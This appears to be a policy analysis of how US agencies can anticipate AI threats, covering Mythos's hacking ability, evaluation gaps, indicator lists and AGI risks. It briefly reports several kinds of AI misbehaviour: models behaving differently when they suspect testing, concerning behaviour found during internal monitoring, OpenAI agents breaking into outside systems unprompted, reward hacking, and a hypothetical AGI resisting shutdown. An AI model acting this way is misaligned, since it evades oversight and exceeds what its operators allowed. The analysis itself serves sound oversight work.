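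Some on-the-record remarks fit the reports. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The internal safeguards limit what the companies' own researchers can do, but don't necessarily halt their work on such attacks completely. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees what and when in encryption. He did not confirm a pause, but his remark suggests that the government had asked for something.

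The companies do not seem entirely happy about it. In their joint statement, they defended pre-release testing of models' cryptographic abilities as best practice and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### When the NSA asked academics to submit their papers

The NSA had tried to manage outside research on cryptography before. In 1976 and 1977 researchers at Stanford and MIT published the first public-key methods, and the agency began to lose its near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within months, after the university and others protested.

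The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. He argued that published research could help foreign governments protect their messages or read American ones. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members came mostly from universities and professional societies in mathematics, computing and engineering, and the NSA's general counsel also took part.

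The NSA first suggested a law that would let the government stop the publication of some papers. The academics would not agree, and in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publishing them. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, a committee of five could give advice, but the author could publish regardless. The NSA director would appoint two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.

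Davida was the only member to dissent. He objected that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that even voluntary restraint would discourage the work that businesses and citizens needed to protect their data. He added that foreign researchers would continue to publish regardless.

Some authors submitted papers to the NSA, which seldom asked for changes. Many others never took part, and the practice faded as the field grew. Informal requests also had limits. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but somebody passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. In the 1990s the government tried to control the export of strong encryption software, but it had largely given up by 2000.

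The NSA has some advantages it lacked in 1980, when it had to persuade hundreds of academics who owed it nothing. Today the strongest models belong to a few companies that want the government's help against spies and its goodwill toward their products, so a few phone calls may be enough. But companies that want these things are less free to refuse a voluntary request than a tenured professor was. The study group also published its proposal together with Davida's objections, while the public knows about the 2026 proposals only because two people spoke to Reuters.

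Davida's point about foreign researchers has become stronger. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. In April, CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Even if the gap is that large, a Chinese developer could probably do the same research within a year.

### Quiet coordination or an earlier warning?

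There are good reasons to keep an attack on encryption quiet at first. A discovery is easier to make once people know it is possible, and a developer with a strong model could tell it where to look. Valsorda needed only the NSA's list of methods to make a plausible guess at the target. An earlier warning would have given adversaries the same clue, perhaps before the companies and agencies had checked the results or tightened security around them.

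Secrecy usually also gives a software maker time to write a fix. That reason for secrecy is weaker here because a replacement already existed in the post-quantum standards, which had been available since 2024. Most organisations hadn't adopted them, and an early warning could have prompted them to switch.

Delay is costly because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, as the NSA says in its own warning. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, an organisation needs y years to change its encryption, and a practical attack is z years away, then some of the data is in danger whenever

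x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, switching to new encryption takes 5 years, and the attack arrives in 15. Records sent just before the switch is finished need protection until year 25, but an attacker who stored them can read them from year 15. Warning the hospital four months earlier could let it finish at most four months sooner, so most records sent during the switch would still be exposed. The earlier warning would matter more to someone who would otherwise spend those months buying equipment whose cryptography can't be updated.

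Outsiders can't tell how long the public waited, because the companies are withholding the dates. If VandeHei is right about the summer, the wait could have been several months. If Anthropic paused in October, officials knew enough to worry at least a month before the NSA's public warning. But VandeHei also reports that the NSA issued the warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

Soghoian worries that the panic will now push organisations into a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems. That is a reason to warn people early and calmly. The agencies could have explained on 2 December that the new standards were sound, that the lattice papers were a separate matter, and that the findings concerned older encryption. The companies said all of this three days later without revealing anything about how to carry out an attack.

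The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so a secret weakness in common encryption could be valuable to it, which makes its silence harder to trust. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses and was exploiting them, but has no evidence that it was. The NSA did eventually urge people to abandon the affected encryption, which it would not have done if its main aim were to preserve its ability to break that encryption. Still, outsiders cannot check whether it would do the same next time.

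A pause in research is harder to justify than secrecy about the results. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts said controls on research would harm national security. Defenders need to know whether a weakness affects one elliptic curve or all of them, and how quickly the attack is getting easier to carry out. If the American companies stop looking, they may not find out until someone else attacks. A short pause could make sense while a company fixes poor security, since unfinished results are also worth stealing. After that, the government could let the work continue and ask the company to keep its findings on isolated computers and limit who sees them.

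## Why do agencies miss threats that are weeks away?

Agencies can miss a threat weeks away because tests often understate what a new model can do. Even when officials hear about a dangerous model in time, they may lack the staff, access or instructions to act. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and turns them into attacks, exposed both weaknesses in 2026. US officials heard about it before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, but CISA, which defends civilian networks, didn't get full access until June.

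### A sudden jump in hacking ability

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at turning them into working attacks. This proved a poor guide to the company's next model, Mythos. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to attack the Firefox browser through flaws it had found there. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos to work overnight on finding a way to attack a program, and had a complete, working attack by morning.

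The March remark was true of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, so an agency that relied on the remark would have been judging the wrong model.

Forecasts based on past progress did not help much either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates a hacking task by how long a human expert would need for it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would have grown by about a third by April. Instead, Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the institute's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. The institute had no harder tasks of this kind to find the model's limit.

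Ability can jump like this because an attack often fails if any one step fails. If a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole attack in about 3% of its attempts. At 97% per step, it will succeed in about 38%. Real models can retry a step, so these figures are illustrative, but they show how a modest general improvement can make a model much more dangerous. Like the British institute, Carlini and colleagues see hacking ability as a by-product of general progress, since Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for it.

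Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds attacks. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

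### Who knew about Mythos, and how fast they acted

Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government, including staff at CISA and CAISI, according to a company official in Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies about AI security a week earlier, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC. Many private companies had more of a head start, as many of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks when it was announced, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

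The NSA was already using Mythos by 19 April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos too. But Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access two days later.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the launch, and the White House had still not set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By early July, CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government software, three people told Reuters, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

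Other departments also waited. A week after the launch, the White House budget office told them to expect more information about access "in the coming weeks". On 7 and 8 May, Anthropic briefed federal technology chiefs on defending their networks, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reports that some of these chiefs still complained in June of having no clear direction on how to get or use the model. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after the launch.

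The government had plenty of warning. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) points to cuts at CISA and to the lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision, which made officials reluctant to discuss the company. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that meetings with company heads achieve little unless staff turn what they learn into policy. It is not publicly known how much the cuts delayed CISA's access.

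Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 50 organisations, so agencies had some time to catch up. If Anthropic had released the model publicly on 7 April, criminals would have had access to it two months before CISA did.

### How tests understate a model

AISI published the first government measurements of Mythos in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But it failed to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on industrial controls.

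The institute then tested a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, partners received this newer version on 7 April, so the first published results described a weaker model than the one partners were already using. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on the company network could be luck. The Cooling Tower results are stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

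#### Stopping too early

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. Testers often do it badly by stopping the model too soon. They usually cap the number of tokens a model may use, to save money and make results comparable. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. The length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert needs, rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, but the increase is still large.

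A low token cap hides the most dangerous abilities first, because long tasks need the most tokens. About 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model took over the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that every model failed that task.

Higher token caps cost more money. At Anthropic's launch prices for Mythos, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read rather than wrote. Ten attempts at the company network would therefore cost at most $125,000. UK AISI describes a measure, proposed by the security firm Irregular, that divides the cost of all the attempts by the number of successes. With six successes in ten, each takeover would cost up to about $21,000. A criminal who expects to steal millions would not find that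 expensive, though a tester might.

The number of attempts also affects what testers find. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The worst flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw like that, a tester who makes ten runs has about a 1% chance of finding it.

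#### Gains after release

A model can also become more capable after testing ends, even if nobody changes its weights, because users build software that divides up the model's work and checks the results. Anthropic's team, for example, had Mythos rank a program's files by how likely each was to contain flaws. They then had separate copies work on different files and another copy check the reports. AISI uses simpler software in its tests and acknowledges that this understates what models can do.

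Users can also improve a model's results by letting it work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved their performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the user. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford these gains.

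Studies differ on how far extra computing during use can improve a model's results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that it eventually stops helping. It also estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much during use to make up for it. The British researchers saw no such limit in their simulated attacks, at least up to 100 million tokens. The kind of task probably explains part of the difference. Extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, and a hacker can run an attack to see whether it succeeds.

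#### Tests that end too soon

Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Before letting its staff use Mythos widely as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review to look for signs that the model might act against the company's wishes. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. By then Anthropic was using Mythos heavily for coding and generating data, which gave it far more chances to see rare behaviour than any short test could.

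Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days, which is enough for many hacking tests. But AISI's researchers estimate that an agent can use billions of tokens on a task that would take a person a week, and testers need to repeat such tasks several times. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and IST reports that Mythos suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

#### Too few people to read the results

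Someone also has to interpret the results. Mythos found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious, and Anthropic hired security experts to check them. By the launch, the experts had reviewed 198 reports, matching the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. This is reassuring about the ratings, but fewer than 1% of the flaws had been completely fixed, and Carlini and colleagues expected that they might eventually have to relax their human checks.

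Agencies have even fewer people for this work. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that there are relatively few technical experts and almost all work in the private sector. Without such experts, an official who learns that a model completed 22 of 32 steps can't easily judge whether to warn the power companies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mythos had left national defence officials deeply unsure how to evaluate cyber risk. A month after the launch, the White House was still "scrambling" to understand what the model could do, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

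### Why most alarms can be false

Agencies that try to avoid surprises by treating every worrying test result as a threat will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare, even when the test is good. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or about 27%, would be dangerous.

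A second test with the same accuracy changes this a great deal, provided that it is independent, meaning that it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The effect depends on whether agencies raise the alarm when both tests flag a model or when either does:

| When agencies raise the alarm | Dangerous models caught (of 20) | Harmless models flagged (of 980) | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
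| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test flags the model | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both tests flag it | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Either test flags it | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% |

Requiring both tests to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but agencies then miss almost four dangerous models instead of two. It would make sense to use the looser rule to decide which models to examine more closely, and the stricter one before doing something disruptive, such as asking a developer to delay a release.

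A second test helps much less if it shares the first one's weakness. If it also flags half of the harmless models that the first test wrongly flags, perhaps because both use the same faulty software, only about 40% of the models that both tests flag are dangerous. Test results are also more reliable when dangerous models are more common. If 20% of frontier models were capable of dangerous hacking, which seems plausible after Mythos, about 82% of the models flagged by a single test would be dangerous.

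Searching for software flaws shows both effects. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Firefox, it checked the model's reports with Address Sanitizer, a program that detects certain memory errors as they happen, rather than asking another AI model for its opinion. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws, and all of them were real. But when Mythos examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it reported five flaws, of which only one, a minor one, was real, according to Epoch AI. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so it probably had few flaws left, and even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when there are few flaws to find.

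### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. Microsoft's outage disrupted email and other workplace tools around the world, and a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. Many people wondered whether somebody was attacking the country with AI. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

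Experience favours the administration's view. Whittaker (2026), who has covered cybersecurity for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that big outages are almost never cyberattacks. Coincidences are also more common than people expect. If large organisations have between them an average of two unrelated newsworthy outages a week, five or more will fall in the same week about 5% of the time, or two or three times a year.

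AI may still have played an indirect part. Organisations are rushing to fix the flaws that AI models find, and a hurried fix can break a system. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such fixes. If several organisations install urgent fixes in the same week, their systems could easily fail together without an attacker.

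An outside analyst would struggle to tell these explanations apart. A bad update and a sabotaged one can both stop a server from starting, and skilled intruders delete their traces. Even if investigators found an intruder, they might not be able to tell from the victim's records whether a person or a model had written the attack.

Officials can't dismiss every such cluster, either. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report a real cyberattack, which breached an unclassified system at the CIA. Agencies would have better reason to suspect a common attacker if several victims had the same previously unknown flaw, or if their machines had contacted the same unfamiliar server. To find such links, agencies need technical details from each victim, which companies may be slow to share while they are still restoring service.

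### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best evidence supports giving models more computing power during tests. AISI now tests models at several token limits, including very high ones, and reports how scores change, so officials can see whether they were still rising when the test stopped. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. That would help agencies with small budgets, but AISI still lists it as an open question.

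There is also good evidence for testing a model again when its developer changes it. AISI saw its first success on Cooling Tower just by switching to a newer version of Mythos. CAISI's agreements already allow testing after release, but an agency has to know that a new version exists before it can test it. Developers could tell agencies about each major version, including those that only their own staff use.

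The case for monitoring models in use is weaker but still persuasive. IST argues that agencies and developers can't rely mainly on tests before release, but the example it cites, Anthropic's experience with Mythos, covers only one company and one model. OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach in its old records also supports monitoring, though it shows that monitoring is of limited use if nobody reads the records for weeks.

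More realistic tests are promising but less proven. AISI plans to add defenders and alarms to its simulated networks, which should help officials distinguish models that can breach only poorly defended organisations from those that can also breach well-defended ones, such as banks.

Nobody has measured how much sooner agencies would act if they had more experts. CSIS recommends a new federally funded research centre with access to developers' training data, algorithms and weights, and money for academics to study models after release. Both seem sensible, but the centre could take years to build. It could be quicker for agencies to agree in advance who gets access to a dangerous model on the first day and what they should do with it. With such an agreement, CISA could have started looking for flaws in government software in April.

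## How can agencies prepare for threats that may be years away?

Agencies can prepare for a distant threat by deciding in advance which signs would show it getting closer, who will watch for each sign and what to do when it appears. They can also start early on defences that take a long time to build. Neither step requires an exact forecast, which helps because experts' estimates of how soon AI could replace them still differ by a decade or so.

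### What intelligence scholars say about warning

Much of the research on warning began with the attack on Pearl Harbor, which took American commanders by surprise even though American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages in 1941. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) drew on 39 volumes of congressional hearings to find out why. According to History News Network, Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the information that pointed to what happened, from noise, the many reports that pointed elsewhere. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack but not before. An unusually high benchmark score today might be a signal that AI has begun to speed up AI research, or it might be noise from a flawed test.

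The economist Thomas Schelling added in the book's foreword that people often can't "rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018)). He also mentioned dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling.

Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for about 30 years, taught analysts to decide beforehand what to look for. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), she defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take before attacking, such as calling up reservists. An indication is evidence that the step is happening. The distinction helps analysts separate what they expect from what they have seen.

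Scholars also distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning means telling leaders that a threat is forming, early enough for them to prepare. Tactical warning means telling them that an attack is under way or about to start. "AI agents will probably be able to break into most hospitals within two years" would be a strategic warning, and "an agent is inside this hospital's network" would be a tactical one. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) argues for dropping both terms because officials define them in contradictory ways, but they are useful here because the two kinds of warning call for very different responses. Proctor also cites two scholars who put the range of strategic warning at six months to two years. Some AI threats that worry officials are more than two years away, so analysts have fewer facts to work with.

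A good warning can still fail to prompt enough action. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, concludes from the public record that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies warned of a major terrorist attack and officials believed them. Officials still didn't take protective measures on the scale the warning called for. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites similar cases from Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where American leaders were pursuing policies that the warnings contradicted. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore treats the success of a warning as a matter of degree. One way to make a warning more useful is to agree in advance how to respond if a particular sign appears.

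### An indicator list for AI that automates AI research

AI that could do AI research might speed up its own improvement, which would leave less time to prepare for every other threat. Barnett writes that companies are racing to build such AI and that governments should pay it particular attention. The list below illustrates how agencies could do this. Its levels are rough judgements that no agency has adopted.

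| Sign | Who can see it | Level that triggers action | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New models beat the trend on public benchmarks | Anyone | Models from two developers score at least 5 points above the trend on the Epoch index | CAISI asks developers for the private figures in the next three rows |
| AI speeds up research inside a company | The developer, and any evaluators it lets in | In a controlled trial, teams with AI finish research projects in half the time | Agencies ask to test new models before staff use them, not just before release |
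| AI agents choose and run experiments themselves | The developer | Agents direct over half of the computing power used for experiments | The developer briefs CAISI and the NSA and tightens security |
| Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability | The developer, with outsiders seeing it months later | The rate of improvement doubles for two quarters in a row | Agencies recalculate their lead times and start slow defences |
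| A foreign laboratory automates its research | The NSA and the CIA | Two independent sources report it | The intelligence director makes it a higher priority and warns American developers |

The public sign in the top row would already have triggered action. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend on the Epoch index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. This isn't a fair test of the list, since anyone setting the trigger level today already knows those scores, and either score could be off by two or three points. But asking developers for figures takes little effort, and a false alarm would do little harm. Agencies should have better evidence before they take more demanding steps.

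According to Proctor, writers on the subject largely agree on six tests of a good indicator:

- timely: it appears early enough to be useful
- observable: somebody can detect it
- valid: it really is connected to the threat
- reliable: different observers would report the same thing
- stable: it keeps its meaning over time
- unique: it doesn't usually appear for other reasons

The share of a developer's code that AI writes is observable, but it is not a very valid measure of how much AI speeds up research. Models could write all the code while people still decided which ideas to test, and the research might go only slightly faster. A controlled trial measures the speed directly but is less timely because it takes months. A sudden shift of chips from serving customers to internal work does not have a unique explanation, because the company may be training its next model.

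Analysts in the Cold War could base their lists of warning signs on history, an adversary's military doctrine and its behavior in recent crises. Nobody has fully automated AI research, so agencies would have to rely mainly on logic and companies' stated plans. They could improve their lists after each surprise, as American analysts did after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

That invasion also shows why signs are hard to sort into early and late ones. Some of the Soviet units had moved to the border in May and waited there until August. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations within days. Grabo reports that most lists no longer separate long-term from short-term signs, partly for this reason. Even before a major war, an adversary may take only a small fraction of the steps on a list, and agencies will detect fewer still. Grabo warns that ticking off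 items has never produced a warning by itself. Writing the list may be the most useful part, because analysts then have to work out in detail what would happen. Davis proposes that the officials who must act on a warning help choose and monitor the indicators.

Barnett doubts that such a list could work in time. Barnett argues that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, and that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return, so governments should act early. This is a serious objection to relying on the signs in the three middle rows, because only the developer can see them promptly and all three could appear within weeks of each other. But Barnett also wants companies to report their models' capabilities to the government, and those reports could at least let agencies watch for these three signs.

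### How much lead time is enough?

Whether a warning is early enough depends on how long the defence takes to build. As an illustration, suppose that some dangerous ability appears when models reach 195 on the Epoch index, 21 points above Fable 5.2's score of 174. (Nobody knows what the real number would be, or whether one exists.) The lead time in months is

12 × (points still to go ÷ points gained per year)

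At the recent trend of 14 points a year, models would take 18 months to reach 195. At double that pace they would take nine. A defence that takes 12 months would be ready in time in the first case and three months late in the second. Any delay before work begins makes this worse:

| Points gained per year | Months until the threshold | Months to spare if work starts now | Months to spare if officials take four months to decide |
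| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 21 | 12 | 0 | 4 months late |
| 28 | 9 | 3 months late | 7 months late |

Agencies can also work backwards from the threshold to decide when to start. Work on a defence that takes 12 months to prepare has to begin when models are 14 points below the threshold at the slower pace, or 28 points below it at the faster one. In this example, the starting point for the faster pace is a score of 167, which models have already passed. An agency that thinks the faster pace is fairly likely should therefore already have started.

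The pace might also change, especially if AI begins to automate AI research. Suppose models gain 14 points a year for six months, then 28 points a year. They would reach 195 after a year, just as a defence started today would be ready. If officials waited six months for proof that progress had accelerated, the defence would be six months late.

Unreleased models shorten the lead time too. If a developer's best internal model scores seven points higher than any model on sale, agencies that look only at public scores will overestimate their lead time by six months at the slower pace.

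Some defences take far longer than 12 months to put in place. Most organisations still hadn't moved to post-quantum encryption two years after NIST published the standards. Software fixes can take days, so agencies can wait for better evidence before asking for them.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after Patel's forecast, in a debate he published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

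The two differ less on what agencies should do now. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. A 20% chance within about two years is high for something that could take most of that time to prepare for.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked at the Defense Department. The headline figure is a count of people, so it doesn't show how common this view is across the government.

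Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress in recent years. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. AI researchers' median date for machines that could outperform people at every task also moved earlier, from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

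Some well-known forecasts have also predicted change too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because reading scans is only one part of the job. Agencies could make the same mistake if they assume that criminals will use a new ability as soon as a model has it.

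AI can now help with the forecasting. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. An agency could cheaply ask such bots thousands of questions every week. But those questions were resolved within months, and good results on them don't show that people or bots can predict AI in 2030. Preparing for a range of dates therefore seems safer for agencies than preparing for the median forecast.

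### Should limits depend on how well a model predicts text?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure models against these limits.

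Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, a model that assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens has a perplexity of 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

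This measure has some advantages over a benchmark. It takes little computation, and it can still distinguish between models that would answer every benchmark question correctly. A developer can also measure it during training, well before it has a product to test. Developers can predict it fairly well from the amount of computing power and data they plan to use, so they could warn agencies before training starts.

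Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Good evidence supports the complaint that perplexity misses a lot. In the British tests described earlier, the same models completed much longer hacking tasks once testers let them use more tokens. Their weights had not changed, so neither had their perplexity. Perplexity also has no natural point at which AI becomes "smarter than people". In 2022, even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, though they were worse at nearly everything else.

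In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, such as a program that works. This can make the model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If the limit applied only to perplexity, companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because they sometimes learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended.

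Gaming might be easier to prevent than Kaplan's other problems. A company could make its model look better or worse by training on the test passages or changing how it splits text into tokens. Agencies could use new, secret passages and measure the predictions per character. The NSA has plenty of text that no developer has trained on. But a company could still stay under the limit by submitting a deliberately weakened model, and agencies would need access to its training records to catch this.

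Perplexity alone therefore looks like a poor basis for limits. It would be more useful as an addition to the indicator list, since agencies that saw an unexpected drop halfway through training could start preparing months before release.

### Planning for artificial general intelligence

An indicator list needs a threat to watch for. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, published a paper in February 2025 on the problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause for national security. One of its two authors summarised them for a Senate subcommittee the next month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists these:

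- A country suddenly gains a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back.
- The balance of power shifts more slowly, in favour of the countries that are best at adopting AGI, which may not be the ones that invented it.
- AGI guides people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- An AGI acts independently, against its makers' intentions, and may resist being turned off.
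- Countries racing to build AGI misjudge each other and start a war.

These problems would give very different amounts of warning. A shift in the balance of power would take years and leave traces in budgets and military exercises, but a wonder weapon might exist only on a company's servers until someone used it. Small versions of some problems have already appeared. Anthropic engineers with no security training got a working attack from Mythos overnight, and OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without being told to. Agencies can study such cases to learn what signs a larger problem would produce.

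Working on one problem may also make another worse, as Mitre pointed out in a later talk, SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, if the United States hurries to build a cyber weapon before China does, it is less likely to face that weapon unprepared. But China may see a reason to attack before the weapon is ready.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to lead it. The committee's job is to study where AI is heading, including towards AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and write policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

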